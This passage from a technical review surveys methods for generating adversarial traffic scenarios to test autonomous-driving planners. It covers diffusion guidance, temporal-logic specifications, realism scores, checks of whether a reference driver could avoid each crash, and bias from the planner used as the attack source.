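For each point *k*, the generator calculates the time *t*(*k*) until the two cars are closest, and the distance *d*(*k*) between them at that moment, if both keep their current velocities. When *t*(*k*) and *d*(*k*) are both near zero, the term is close to −1, its lowest value. The constants *λ* set how quickly the term rises towards 0 as the time or distance grows. A separate energy penalises the adversary for getting too close to the edge of the road.

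Used directly, the time-to-collision energy draws the adversary towards the ego vehicle's current position. This often causes an abrupt crash that gives the planner no time to respond. Pal and colleagues therefore compare the adversary's position at point *k* with the ego vehicle's position a few points later. For example, if the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and the lead is one second, the adversary aims for a place 15 m further along the road. The adversary gets there about a second before the ego vehicle and blocks its path instead of driving into its side.

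The generator can also apply energies in sequence. A car 40 m ahead in the next lane could cut in without creating any danger, so the generator first makes it brake, then switches to the lane-change energy once the gap has shrunk to a set distance. If the car is already close, it can cut in first and then brake. The trigger for braking works only once, so an adversary that has begun to brake keeps braking even if the ego vehicle drops back.

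*CCFM* (2026) uses constraints instead of the gradual push. It selects the most threatening type of collision that is physically possible and a vehicle to cause it. A flow-matching model generates the motion, and a numerical correction adjusts the motion until it meets the constraints for that collision. Because *CCFM* selects the vehicle and collision type while the simulation is running, different planners could face different adversaries in a fixed test unless the tester stores those selections.

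### Choosing the type of collision

An energy based on distance or time to collision does not determine which part of the ego vehicle the adversary hits. Chang and colleagues control this with partial diffusion, which starts denoising from a rough version of the attack instead of pure noise.

A simple rule produces the draft by finding where the centre lines of the two cars' lanes meet, then picking an acceleration and a sideways offset that should produce the desired collision, given where the ego vehicle plans to go. The generator adds noise to this draft as in training, but stops at step *k* = *γK*, where *K* is the full number of denoising steps, here 100, and *γ* is a ratio the tester chooses. If *γ* is 0.4, the generator adds the noise of step 40, then removes it in 40 guided steps. At *γ* = 0 the adversary follows the draft exactly, and near *γ* = 1 almost nothing of the draft remains.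 The generator produces a new draft each time the cars replan.

The unaltered drafts caused collisions in 26.8% of scenes, but the adversary steered far too sharply. With *γ* = 0.2, its peak sideways acceleration was 87% lower and the collision rate was 14.6%. Higher values of *γ* gave collision rates between 9.8% and 17.1%, with no clear trend, and ordinary guidance without a draft gave 7.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of about 41 scenes, so most of the settings differ by only a few crashes.

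The clearer benefit of the drafts is more varied collisions. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues ran each scene with drafts offset by −2, 0 and 2 m and compared the results with three random samples from ordinary guidance. The variance of the collision point rose from 1.62 with ordinary guidance to 5.44 with the drafts, and the collision angle also varied more. The relative speed at impact varied less, so the drafts gave more control over where the cars collided than over how fast.

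### Writing the scenario as a specification

Because an energy only ranks paths, the sampler can return a low-energy path that is not the scenario the tester asked for, such as a cut-in that ends half a lane short. Zeng and colleagues instead write each scenario as a list of conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always between 1 and 3 seconds" or "at some moment before 4 seconds". Each condition, or clause, specifies the one road user that can be moved to satisfy it and the others that can only be observed.

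| Main conditions for a cut-in | Road user it may move |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 4 s, the adversary is 1 to 15 m ahead and within 0.5 m of the lane's centre, where it stays for 0.8 s | Adversary |
| The gap becomes unsafe even for an ego vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² | Adversary |
| The adversary never touches an ego vehicle that does not react | Adversary |
| After a reaction delay, the ego vehicle stays clear of the adversary | Ego vehicle |
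| After the delay, the ego vehicle stays in its lane and on the road | Ego vehicle |

The solver turns each condition into a margin, which is positive when the condition holds. For example, if the gap must exceed 1 m and is 3 m, the margin is 2 m. The solver divides each margin by a typical size for that quantity. If a condition must always hold, the solver takes the smallest margin over the period, and if it must hold only at some moment, the largest. The solver can therefore use the same formula to guide the search and to check whether the result is acceptable.

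The solver generates a scenario in these steps:

1. It takes an original scene in which the ego vehicle drives without crashing.
2. It changes the adversary's motion as little as it can until the adversary's conditions hold. Meanwhile the ego vehicle drives on as in the original scene.
3. It fixes the adversary's motion and finds the moment when the attack becomes visible. For a cut-in, this is when the adversary has been more than 0.5 m off its original line for 0.4 s.
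4. It leaves the ego vehicle on its original course for another 0.6 s, the reaction delay, and then finds the smallest response that meets the ego vehicle's conditions.
5. A monitor evaluates every condition exactly and accepts or rejects the scenario.

A diffusion model can generate the original scenes, but the solver edits them after sampling is finished. Zeng and colleagues first tried to guide the model during sampling, but the next denoising step pulled the cars back towards normal driving.

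The order of the steps matters because the ego vehicle's safety and the adversary's attack are opposing goals. Zeng and colleagues show this by solving one original scene from the US-101 highway in different ways. When the solver could move both cars to meet either condition, the easiest way to make the ego vehicle safe was to push the adversary back, which removed the attack. When the solver could move only the ego vehicle to meet the safety condition and only the adversary to meet the attack condition, but still handled both together, it produced the cut-in mentioned earlier. The adversary ended at a standstill because each time the ego vehicle braked and the gap grew, the adversary had to slow down further to make the gap unsafe again. An ego vehicle that kept its original speed would have hit the adversary. The specification requires an unsafe gap and not a collision, so the monitor rejected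 the scenario. When the solver fixed the attack first, the adversary cut in and slowed down, and the ego vehicle avoided it by braking at 2.8 m/s².

The same problems appeared across 400 attempts to generate cut-in and braking scenarios. The full method produced a valid scenario in 71% of attempts, according to checks that shared no code with the specification. The share fell to 1% when conditions could move either car. It was 66% when each condition moved only its own car but the solver handled both cars together, and 41% of the cut-ins in that version hit an ego vehicle that had not reacted. When the solver handled the attack first, at most 1% of cut-ins hit an ego vehicle that had not reacted.

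The monitor accepted 204 scenarios, of which 203 passed the separate checks. It also rejected 81 of the 284 scenarios that would have passed. This strictness suits a fixed test, because rejecting a valid scenario only wastes computing time, while accepting an invalid one distorts every planner's failure rate.

A language model can write the specification from a plain description, and a program then checks it for errors, such as an ego vehicle that responds before the attack is visible. The program rejected 111 of 698 first drafts and returned them for repair. The process produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 common crash types. It is unreliable at junctions. Even with the researchers' own specification, turning scenarios were valid in 13% of attempts on one dataset and at most 2% on another.

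### Measuring realism

Most of these papers measure realism with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values in one histogram have to move to turn it into another. If every simulated car accelerated 0.5 m/s² harder than its recorded counterpart, the distance would be 0.5 m/s². Chang and colleagues normalise the histograms for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, calculate the distance for each, and average the three. Lower scores are more realistic. Their method scored 0.38 and STRIVE 0.85 when both attacked the same rule-based planner.

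The realism score does not detect every kind of unrealistic driving. When Chang and colleagues removed the terms that keep cars on their routes and away from each other, the adversary left the road in 23.1% of scenes instead of 13.8%, but the realism score stayed at 0.58. A car can drive smoothly across a pavement without changing the acceleration histogram.

Scores also vary with the planner, and the same generator scored between 0.57 and 0.86 against five planners. Pal and colleagues report 0.38 and 0.36 for their adversary against two planners and consider this comparable to Chang and colleagues' 0.38. But Pal and colleagues' measure also includes speed and covers only the adversary, while Chang and colleagues' figure covers all the other vehicles.

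Zeng and colleagues give reference values for interpreting the scores. On the nuScenes dataset, two random halves of the recorded vehicles differed by 0.15 m/s² in acceleration. The vehicles later used as adversaries differed from the recordings by 0.47 in the original scenes and by 0.89 after the attack was added. They drove less typically under the attack, as expected, and a score near zero would suggest that nothing dangerous had happened. Adversaries made with a hand-weighted objective scored about the same, 0.86, but moved an average of 8.6 m from their original paths, compared with 4.8 m for those that scored 0.89.

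### Control and cost

*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) runs two search methods and its own diffusion method against the same rule-based planner. The diffusion model removes noise from compressed descriptions of the paths, similar to STRIVE's lists of numbers. It generates several candidates and favours those with physically possible accelerations.

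| Method | Adversary hits ego vehicle | Adversary leaves road | Adversary hits another vehicle | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wang and colleagues | 24.7% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 338 s |
| Search by Rempe and colleagues | 22.7% | 18.9% | 0.9% | 610 s |
| Guided diffusion by Peng and colleagues | 38.2% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 172 s |

Guided diffusion was faster and caused more collisions with the ego vehicle, but its adversary also hit bystanders far more often, and a tester would have to remove those scenarios. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) attributes the slowness of the two searches to having to run the planner repeatedly. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in speed, with their method taking 105 seconds and STRIVE taking 427. The times depend heavily on the set-up. STRIVE's own paper gives six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

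Zeng and colleagues' solver takes 194 seconds for one run on a single processor thread, about twice as long as the hand-weighted objective. On a graphics card, with 128 scenes in a batch and up to five versions of each, it finished 654 scenes an hour, or one every 5.5 seconds, not counting the time to sample the original scenes. The researchers needed 480 runs to retune the weights of the hand-weighted objective, and they would have to repeat this for every new type of scenario or dataset.

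The methods also differ in how precisely a tester can set the severity. Chang and colleagues raised the weight of their time-to-collision term from 0 to 1 and then 2, and the collision rate rose from 48.2% to 53.6% and then 60.7%. The weight has no physical meaning, so a tester has to run the scenarios to learn how hard they are. Zeng and colleagues can specify severity in physical units by requiring that the ego vehicle would have to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop behind the adversary. In braking scenarios, this condition raised the median braking needed to avoid a collision from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s². The median is below 4 because avoiding contact during a five-second scenario can take less braking than stopping with a safety gap, which the condition is based on. The condition also reduced the number of valid scenarios from 73 to 64 out of 100.

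### What to save

If the test replays recorded motion, the tester should save every road user's finished path, including its position, heading, speed and size at every timestep, along with the map and the ego vehicle's starting state. The test can then be rerun without the generator. The searches by Wang et al. and Rempe et al. and the solver by Zeng et al. all produce paths of this kind.

Pal and colleagues' adversary has no finished path to save, because it replans as the ego vehicle moves. To keep such a generator fixed, the tester has to save everything that determines its output:

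- the model's weights and the code that samples from it
- the energies and all their settings, including *β*, the lead time, the trigger distances, the target speeds and the number of denoising steps
- the original scene and the vehicle that acts as the adversary
- the random seeds, which are the numbers that start the random number generator
- the simulator's version and settings, including how often the adversary replans

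The adversary needs its own random number generator. If it shares one with the planner, the adversary's noise depends on how many random numbers the planner draws. The tester can also generate the adversary's path once and replay it for every planner, but a replayed adversary can't react to what the planner does.

Saved settings do not always reproduce exactly the same numbers. Zeng and colleagues solved 329 samples both in batches and one at a time on the same type of processor. The results were identical to the last bit in 328 cases and differed by two millionths of a metre in the other. A difference that small is harmless in a finished path, but it can grow in closed loop, where the planner and the adversary react to each other. It is therefore worth also saving the path the adversary actually drove in each rollout.

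The tester should also keep a list of the rejected cases, with the reason for each. If 1,000 scenes yield 300 usable attacks, the test covers the kinds of scene in which the generator succeeded, which may not be typical. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues dropped 30% of 3,800 extra samples before trying to solve them. In some the ego vehicle already crashed or left the road, some had no suitable adversary, and in others a cut-in was impossible. On another dataset they dropped 54% of the scenes they had considered for their main comparison. Most of the dropped scenes were on hand-made or simulated maps. Without the list, a reader could assume that the test covers those maps as thoroughly as recorded highways.

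## Checking that a good driver could avoid each crash

If an adversary cuts in so late that no car could stop in time, every planner crashes, so the scenario doesn't help the tester tell which planner is better. nuPlan's scoring would still count the crash as the ego vehicle's fault.

Unavoidable crashes also make planners look more alike than they are. Suppose 40 of 100 scenarios are unavoidable, and one planner fails 10 of the other 60 while another fails 20. The second planner fails twice as often on the avoidable scenarios, but the failure rates over the whole set are 50% and 60%. Testers therefore look for a response that would have prevented each crash, and finding one shows that the scenario is avoidable. Unavoidable scenarios don't belong in a failure rate, but testers can still use them to compare how severe each planner's crashes are.

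### The arithmetic of a cut-in

Take an ego vehicle at 25 m/s and a car at 20 m/s that cuts in 10 m ahead and holds its speed. The ego vehicle closes the gap at 5 m/s. During a reaction time of 0.5 seconds it uses up 2.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m in which to lose the extra 5 m/s. The braking this takes is

$$b = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\, t_r)} = \frac{5^2}{2 \times 7.5} \approx 1.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

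where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *g* the gap and *t_r* the reaction time. With a gap of 3 m, only half a metre is left after the reaction, and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 25 m/s². No car can do that, since tyres on a dry road manage about 8 m/s².

| Gap at the cut-in | No reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.3 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2.1 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
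| 3 m | 4.2 m/s² | 25 m/s² | Crash before braking | Crash before braking |

The assumed reaction time matters as much as the brakes. With instant reactions, even the 3 m cut-in needs only firm braking.

### The recorded driver and the optimiser

AdvSim uses the simplest check, which rules out any attack that would hit the human driver's recorded path. This guarantees at least one safe way through. However, it passes only attacks that the recorded driver could have ignored. In the 10 m cut-in, a driver who held 25 m/s would hit the other car after two seconds, so AdvSim would discard the scenario even though gentle braking prevents the crash.

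Rempe and colleagues drop this restriction and look for an escape after the attack. A second optimisation keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and searches for an ego path that avoids a collision and is still likely under the traffic model. If the search fails, they discard the scenario. The search found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes with a rule-based planner and 82.4% of those with a replay of the human's path. Crashes from behind most often had no escape, usually because the following car was driving carelessly.

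A crash may be avoidable even if the search fails, because an optimiser can miss a solution. A successful search can be misleading too, because the optimiser is given the adversary's whole path in advance. In the 3 m cut-in, the ego vehicle could avoid the crash by braking at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds before the other car moves over, slowing to 20 m/s. But a real driver would have had no reason to brake that early.

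Optimisers often move the ego vehicle off its original course before the attack is visible. This happened in 87% of 400 attempts when Zeng and colleagues let their solver change the vehicle's motion from the start of the scenario.

### A response that starts when the attack is visible

Zeng and colleagues therefore call a scenario avoidable only if the ego vehicle can keep to its original course through their 0.6-second reaction delay and then continue without touching anyone or leaving the road. Being struck from behind doesn't count as a failure. The delay starts when the attack becomes visible, which in a braking scenario is once the car ahead has braked harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.

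Even with this delay, the solver has access to the adversary's future motion. Zeng and colleagues added a check that doesn't use this information. In it, the ego vehicle keeps its course until the delay is over, then brakes in its lane at up to 8 m/s². They applied it to the 284 cut-in and braking scenarios that had passed the separate checks, of which the monitor had accepted 203 and rejected 81. Braking at 2.0 m/s² or less was enough to prevent the crash in all 284. The one scenario that the monitor wrongly accepted failed only a test of whether the motion was drivable.

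A limit of 8 m/s² excludes very little from a set of scenarios where 2 m/s² is always enough. The limit matters more as the attacks get harder. When the researchers asked for more severe braking scenarios, the hardest required 4.0 m/s², close to their solver's maximum of 4.5 m/s² for the ego vehicle.

A planner can fail a scenario that simple braking would have solved, and these are the failures a test should count. Zeng and colleagues also ran a simple reactive planner for reference, which failed in 8% of their scenarios and 1% of the original scenes. In seven of its eight failures, it crashed into the adversary when the braking response would have avoided the crash.

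### Staying near the physical limit

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the scenario generator. It trains an adversary to cause crashes that a better planner would avoid, rather than crashes that physics makes unavoidable.

Their feasibility score starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance formulas from the company Mobileye. RSS is deliberately cautious and would rule out many near-crashes that a driver could still prevent. Ruan and colleagues remove the reaction time and assume the hardest possible braking, which gives a much shorter distance, *d*_limit. They then calculate

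$$\sigma = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{\max(d_{\text{limit}} - d - l,\; 0)}{d_{\text{limit}}} \right\rVert$$

The calculation covers two directions, along the road and across it. In each direction, *d* is the actual clearance and *l* is the extra room the ego vehicle could gain by accelerating away from the expected collision, for example by steering. With one second to impact and a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², *l* is 2 m, about the width of a car. The double bars combine the two shortfalls into one number. A score below zero means neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash.

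At each training step, the method checks whether the score is below a chosen threshold or about to fall below it. If so, the adversary learns to make the situation solvable again. Otherwise, it learns to make the situation more dangerous. Ruan and colleagues check every step because an average over the whole run could hide a few unsolvable moments.

The adversary caused crashes in 89.3% of runs, averaged over three planners and eight types of scenario. The strongest competing method, ChatScene, caused crashes in 83.1% and produced a larger share of physically impossible moments, even excluding the last 0.8 seconds before impact.

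A limit based on physics suits a fixed test because it is the same for every planner. An earlier method called FREA bases its limit on the ability of the planner under test, so the limit changes from one planner to the next. But a physical limit that ignores reaction time is too generous to be the only screen. Under such a limit, the 3 m cut-in is solvable by braking at 4.2 m/s², although a driver who needs half a second to react will always crash.

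### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulators need a similar check when they decide whether to approve a vehicle. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human stands ready to take over. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event: cut-ins, cut-outs and braking by the car ahead. Under the regulation, the automated system should prevent any accident that the model driver can prevent.

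The amended UN regulation puts its guidance on critical scenarios in Annex 3. The regulation is still changing, and *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from OICA, the international association of carmakers, would revise the rules on reporting incidents.

One of the two models is the Fuzzy Safety Model. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, set out its formulas. At every step it calculates two numbers between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). The first, *P*, measures whether the ego vehicle could stop in time if the car ahead suddenly braked at 7 m/s². The second, *C*, measures how close the two cars are to colliding if they carry on as they are. The model then chooses its braking in m/s²:

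$$b = \begin{cases} 4 + 2C & \text{if } C > 0 \\ 4P & \text{if } C = 0 \end{cases}$$

It therefore brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. The brakes respond after 0.75 seconds, and braking then takes almost another half second to build up to 6 m/s².

In the 10 m cut-in, *C* is 0 and *P* is 1, so the model driver's first braking command is 4 m/s², and it avoids the crash. With a gap of 6 m, *C* is 0.84 and the command is 5.7 m/s². By the time the brakes respond, 2.25 m of the gap remain. Full braking would be enough if it came at once, but the force builds up gradually, so the model driver needs 3.2 m and crashes.

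If the reaction time starts when the other car is in the lane, this driver needs a gap of about 7 m. Zeng and colleagues' response, which brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.6-second delay, needs 4.6 m if the brakes act at once. A test that includes the same cut-in at 5 m and 6 m will therefore keep both versions if its reference is Zeng and colleagues' response, but drop both if its reference is this driver.

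### Assigning blame with a model driver

Xiao and colleagues use the Fuzzy Safety Model to decide who is to blame for a crash. Their system, CARS, replays the adversary's motion exactly and lets the model control the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. If the model avoids the crash, the planner was at fault.

They repeated this with two other references, RSS and a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver. They also applied all three to crashes produced by earlier generators. The table gives the share of crashes each reference avoids.

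| Source of the crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| Safe-Sim (Chang and colleagues), city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Rule that intercepts the ego vehicle, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE (Rempe and colleagues), city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

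The CARS figures for city streets come from 408 crashes. All three references avoid 73.8% of them, and all three fail to avoid 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the crash counts as the planner's fault depends on the choice of reference. The Safe-Sim figures correspond to only 13 of about 29 crashes.

The reward that trains the CARS adversary has no term for the reference driver. The adversary earns reward for hitting the ego vehicle and for closing in on it steadily, both along the road and sideways. A steady approach gives the ego vehicle time to react, which may explain why the reference driver can avoid so many of the crashes.

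### Waymo's reference drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with a model called NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), which estimates when an attentive human would react to a threat. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses the model to assess Waymo's cars in reconstructions of fatal collisions.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, or Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also models the driver's action, which can be braking, swerving or both. Waymo has released the research code under a licence that allows academic benchmarking but not commercial use.

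*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver judges another car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow, so the driver misses small changes far away. The driver then predicts many possible paths for the other car, assuming it will follow the rules of the road until it breaks one.

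The driver makes a whole new plan only when evidence that the current one is going wrong has built up to a threshold. The driver then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a collision against keeping speed, staying in lane and not braking or steering harshly. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The model therefore computes the reaction time instead of using a fixed setting. In one run, both cars drove at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead braked hard. The driver needed 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, another 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move the foot, or 1.4 seconds in total. Across many runs with short gaps, the average reaction time was about one second, longer than the delays in the other references. At 25 m/s with a gap of one second, the driver braked and steered.

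Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in a driving simulator. In one situation, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at an angle that left no obvious way to avoid it. Most of the 21 or 22 participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers had the model compare ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6% of runs.

A tester who used the original model to screen scenarios would probably drop this one, even though a driver who could consider more options would often have avoided the crash. The tester first has to decide whether a planner should match a human or do what is physically possible. Because the model's results vary between runs, the tester also needs a cut-off, such as keeping a scenario if the model avoids the crash in at least half of its runs.

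Waymo presents ReD as a careful and competent driver model that can assess thousands of scenarios automatically, but the published version is more limited. Schumann and colleagues fitted it by hand to data from ordinary drivers and programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation, although they think a general version is feasible. The published version did generalize to an intersection scenario that they had not used for fitting.

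### When the reference decides the result

The main objection to screening is that the choice of reference can decide the result. STRIVE's search found a way to avoid more than 80% of its crashes, but in Xiao and colleagues' comparison the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 7.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the crashes and planners were different, but part of the gap probably comes from the references. STRIVE's search can steer and uses information about the future, while the Fuzzy Safety Model can only brake along a fixed path.

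At high closing speeds, steering can often prevent a crash that braking cannot. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and a car moving at 5 m/s pulls out 30 m ahead. After a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, 20 m remain, and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than its tyres can manage. But it still has one second before impact, enough to move 2 m sideways at an acceleration of 4 m/s². If the next lane is free, it can steer around the car, so a check that considers only braking would misclassify this crash as unavoidable.

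Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that the 88.7% is a minimum, because a driver who can also steer can avoid any crash that a driver who only brakes can avoid. Their reference is least suited to roundabouts, where much of the danger comes from the side.

A minimum count of avoidable crashes is enough to show that a set contains many of them, but the crashes it leaves out can change a comparison between planners. Suppose a driver could avoid a crash in 60 of 100 scenarios by braking, in another 20 only by steering, and in the last 20 not at all. Planner A brakes well but rarely swerves, while planner B brakes a little late but swerves when needed. A count based only on braking would leave out the 20 scenarios where swerving could give B an advantage.

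| | Planner A fails | Planner B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60 scenarios avoidable by braking | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| 20 scenarios avoidable only by steering | 18 (90%) | 5 (25%) |
| All 80 avoidable scenarios | 24 (30%) | 14 (17.5%) |

Planner A looks safer when the test includes only crashes that a good driver could avoid by braking, but planner B looks safer when it also includes crashes that the driver could avoid by steering. Both results are correct for the scenarios they cover.

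A tester can best answer the objection by reporting results for several reference drivers of different strengths. These could be the driver from Regulation 157, one that reacts faster and brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, and one that can also steer. For each, the tester would report how many scenarios remain and how often each planner fails on them. If the planners rank in the same order each time, the choice of reference did not decide the ranking. If the order changes, readers can see which kind of scenario changed it. Xiao and colleagues argue similarly for reporting where their three references disagree instead of giving a single failure rate.

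The tester can do all this before any planner runs if the scenarios use recorded motion. If they use a frozen adversary policy instead, the tester has to run the references afterwards, against the motion saved from each crash, as CARS does.

Checking afterwards whether a good driver could have avoided a crash can excuse a planner for a danger it helped to create. If a planner speeds up to 30 m/s before the 10 m cut-in, it closes at 10 m/s and, after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, would have to brake at 10 m/s². A reference driver who takes over at that speed also crashes, so the planner isn't blamed. The reference driver in CARS takes over at the planner's speed. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* distinguishes staying out of a conflict from responding once it has begun, and a check that starts with the attack covers only the response. To cover both, the tester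 can also run the reference driver from the start of the scenario, at the speed that driver would have chosen.

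## Keeping the scenarios independent of the planners compared

A test can be unfair to one of the planners even if every crash in it is avoidable. Many generators search for attacks by running one planner, known as the source planner, and keep the attacks that work against it. If the source planner is also in the comparison, it is at a disadvantage because the attacks were selected to fit its weaknesses rather than those of the other planners.

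### One comparison with four source planners

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in 2021. They ran their AdvSim search against each of four driving systems in turn, which gave four sets of scenarios, and then tested all four systems on every set. All four systems plan from lidar data:

- IL directly imitates the human driver's path.
- NMP learns a map of how costly each position on the road would be.
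- PLT detects and predicts other road users, then picks a path using a learned mix of hand-written safety costs.
- P3 predicts which parts of the road will be occupied and treats them as dangerous.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each system's five-second plan led to a collision.

| Scenarios made against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | **25.2** | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
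| NMP | 24.9 | **42.2** | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | **31.6** | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | **32.0** |
| None (original scenes) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |

In each of the first four rows, the source planner has the highest collision rate. A tester who made scenarios only against IL would report that P3 is the safest of the four, with a 6.8% collision rate, while one who made them only against P3 would report that it is the most dangerous, at 32.0%, and that PLT is the safest. P3 also does best in the original scenes and on the sets made against NMP and PLT, so it seems to come last on its own set because those scenarios were made against it.

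The columns show how specific each attack is to the planner it targeted. P3 collides in 32.0% of the scenarios made against it and in at most 14.0% of the others. IL's collision rate hardly depends on which planner the scenarios were made against, and is slightly higher on those made against P3 than on its own. IL already collided in a fifth of the original scenes, which left fewer scenes where the search could add a collision.

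A weak source planner can also produce a weak test. PLT and P3 collided less often in the scenarios made against IL than in the original scenes, possibly because the search moved a car that had endangered them in its original position. The scenarios made against P3 were the hardest for the other systems, which collided in 24.3% of them on average, compared with 11.1% of those made against IL.

These numbers come from systems that are at least five years old and were tested in open loop. Some of the attacks also worked by hiding a pedestrian from the lidar, which can't happen to a planner that receives exact object positions. The effect may therefore differ in size for current planners, but the cause is the same whenever a search keeps the attacks that work best on the planner it is running.

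*Challenger* (2025) kept scenes in which one camera-based system failed and found that many of them also made three other systems fail. Xiao and colleagues trained an adversary against one diffusion planner, froze it, and ran it against two others. The Fuzzy Safety Model could avoid 88.7% of the original planner's crashes, and 87.8% and 86.0% of the other two planners' crashes. The crashes were therefore about equally avoidable, but these percentages cover only runs that ended in a crash, so they don't show whether the original planner crashed more often than the others. In the frozen-policy test by Nie and colleagues, the planner used for training did lose the most points.

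### Other ways a planner can influence the test

Selecting scenarios by how one planner performs can bias the comparison, even if the tester doesn't attack any planner. Suppose planners A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios, 40 of which both fail. If the tester makes the test harder by keeping only the 100 scenarios that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails 40%, although the two failed equally often on the full set. Test14-hard has this problem whenever PDM is in the comparison, because it consists of the scenarios where PDM did worst.

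The original scenes can also come from one of the planners. For scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of road maps and recorded or simulated traffic, Zeng and colleagues used the plan that Diffusion Planner produced at the start of each scene as the ego vehicle's original path. They dropped every scene in which this plan crashed or left the road (37% of the full set) and later tested Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner on the resulting scenarios.

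This could help or hurt Diffusion Planner. The test contains no scene in which its first plan fails without an attack, but each attack is also aimed at the path that Diffusion Planner prefers. Zeng and colleagues checked by repeating the work with another planner's paths, which ruled out only 5% of the cases:

| Source of the ego vehicle's original path | Diffusion Planner's extra failures under attack | Flow Planner's extra failures under attack |
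|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 10 points | 15 points |
| Another planner | 7 points | 18 points |

The attacks hurt Flow Planner more in both versions, so the ranking did not depend on the source of the paths. But the gap grew from 5 points to 11 when Diffusion Planner no longer supplied the paths. The two sets contain different scenes and the estimates are uncertain, so the change may have other causes.

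Pal and colleagues show that a single trained diffusion model can serve as both planner and generator, driving the ego vehicle and producing the attacks. Such a planner may predict the adversary's movements better than other planners can, because the attacks start from its own predictions of traffic. Training a separate planner and generator on the same recordings could give the planner a weaker form of this advantage.

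### Training on scenarios from the test's generator

Developers often use adversarial scenarios to improve a planner. If they train it on scenarios from the same generator that produced the test, its score may improve because it drives more safely, or only because it has learned patterns specific to that generator.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes an example of the second kind. After training on Challenger-style scenes, the camera-based planner DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate of the versions compared on Challenger's open-loop test. In closed loop on a different benchmark, it collided in 38.8% of runs, up from 37.5% before the training.

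Zeng and colleagues tested for this with two generators. They fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on its usual nuPlan data, with generated scenarios making up one ninth of the training samples. They tested each version in closed loop on 616 difficult scenarios from their own generator and 640 from the hand-weighted objective described earlier. The training and test scenes came from different maps or recording periods. Each failure rate is the mean of three training runs.

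| Scenarios added to the training data | Fails on Zeng and colleagues' scenarios | Fails on hand-weighted scenarios | Fails on original scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| Original scenes without attacks | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues' | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% |
| Hand-weighted | 29.8% | 50.5% | 1.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues', longer following distance | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% |
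| The same, with harder braking attacks | 24.2% | 43.1% | 1.8% |
| Hand-weighted variant, longer following distance | 21.7% | 42.5% | 1.6% |

Training on the hand-weighted scenarios improved the planner's results on Zeng and colleagues' test by 7.0 points, while training on Zeng and colleagues' own scenarios improved them by only 2.8. This suggests that the planner did not mainly learn patterns specific to one generator. If it had, each kind of training data should have helped most on its own generator's test.

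The response the planner learned to copy mattered more. When the researchers changed the ego vehicle's escape path in the training scenarios to keep a 1.5-second gap to the car ahead, failures fell by about 7 more points on both tests, although the attacks were the same. The planner also became more cautious in general. On the original scenes, the versions trained with the longer gap covered about 4% less of the recorded driver's distance than the version without added scenarios.

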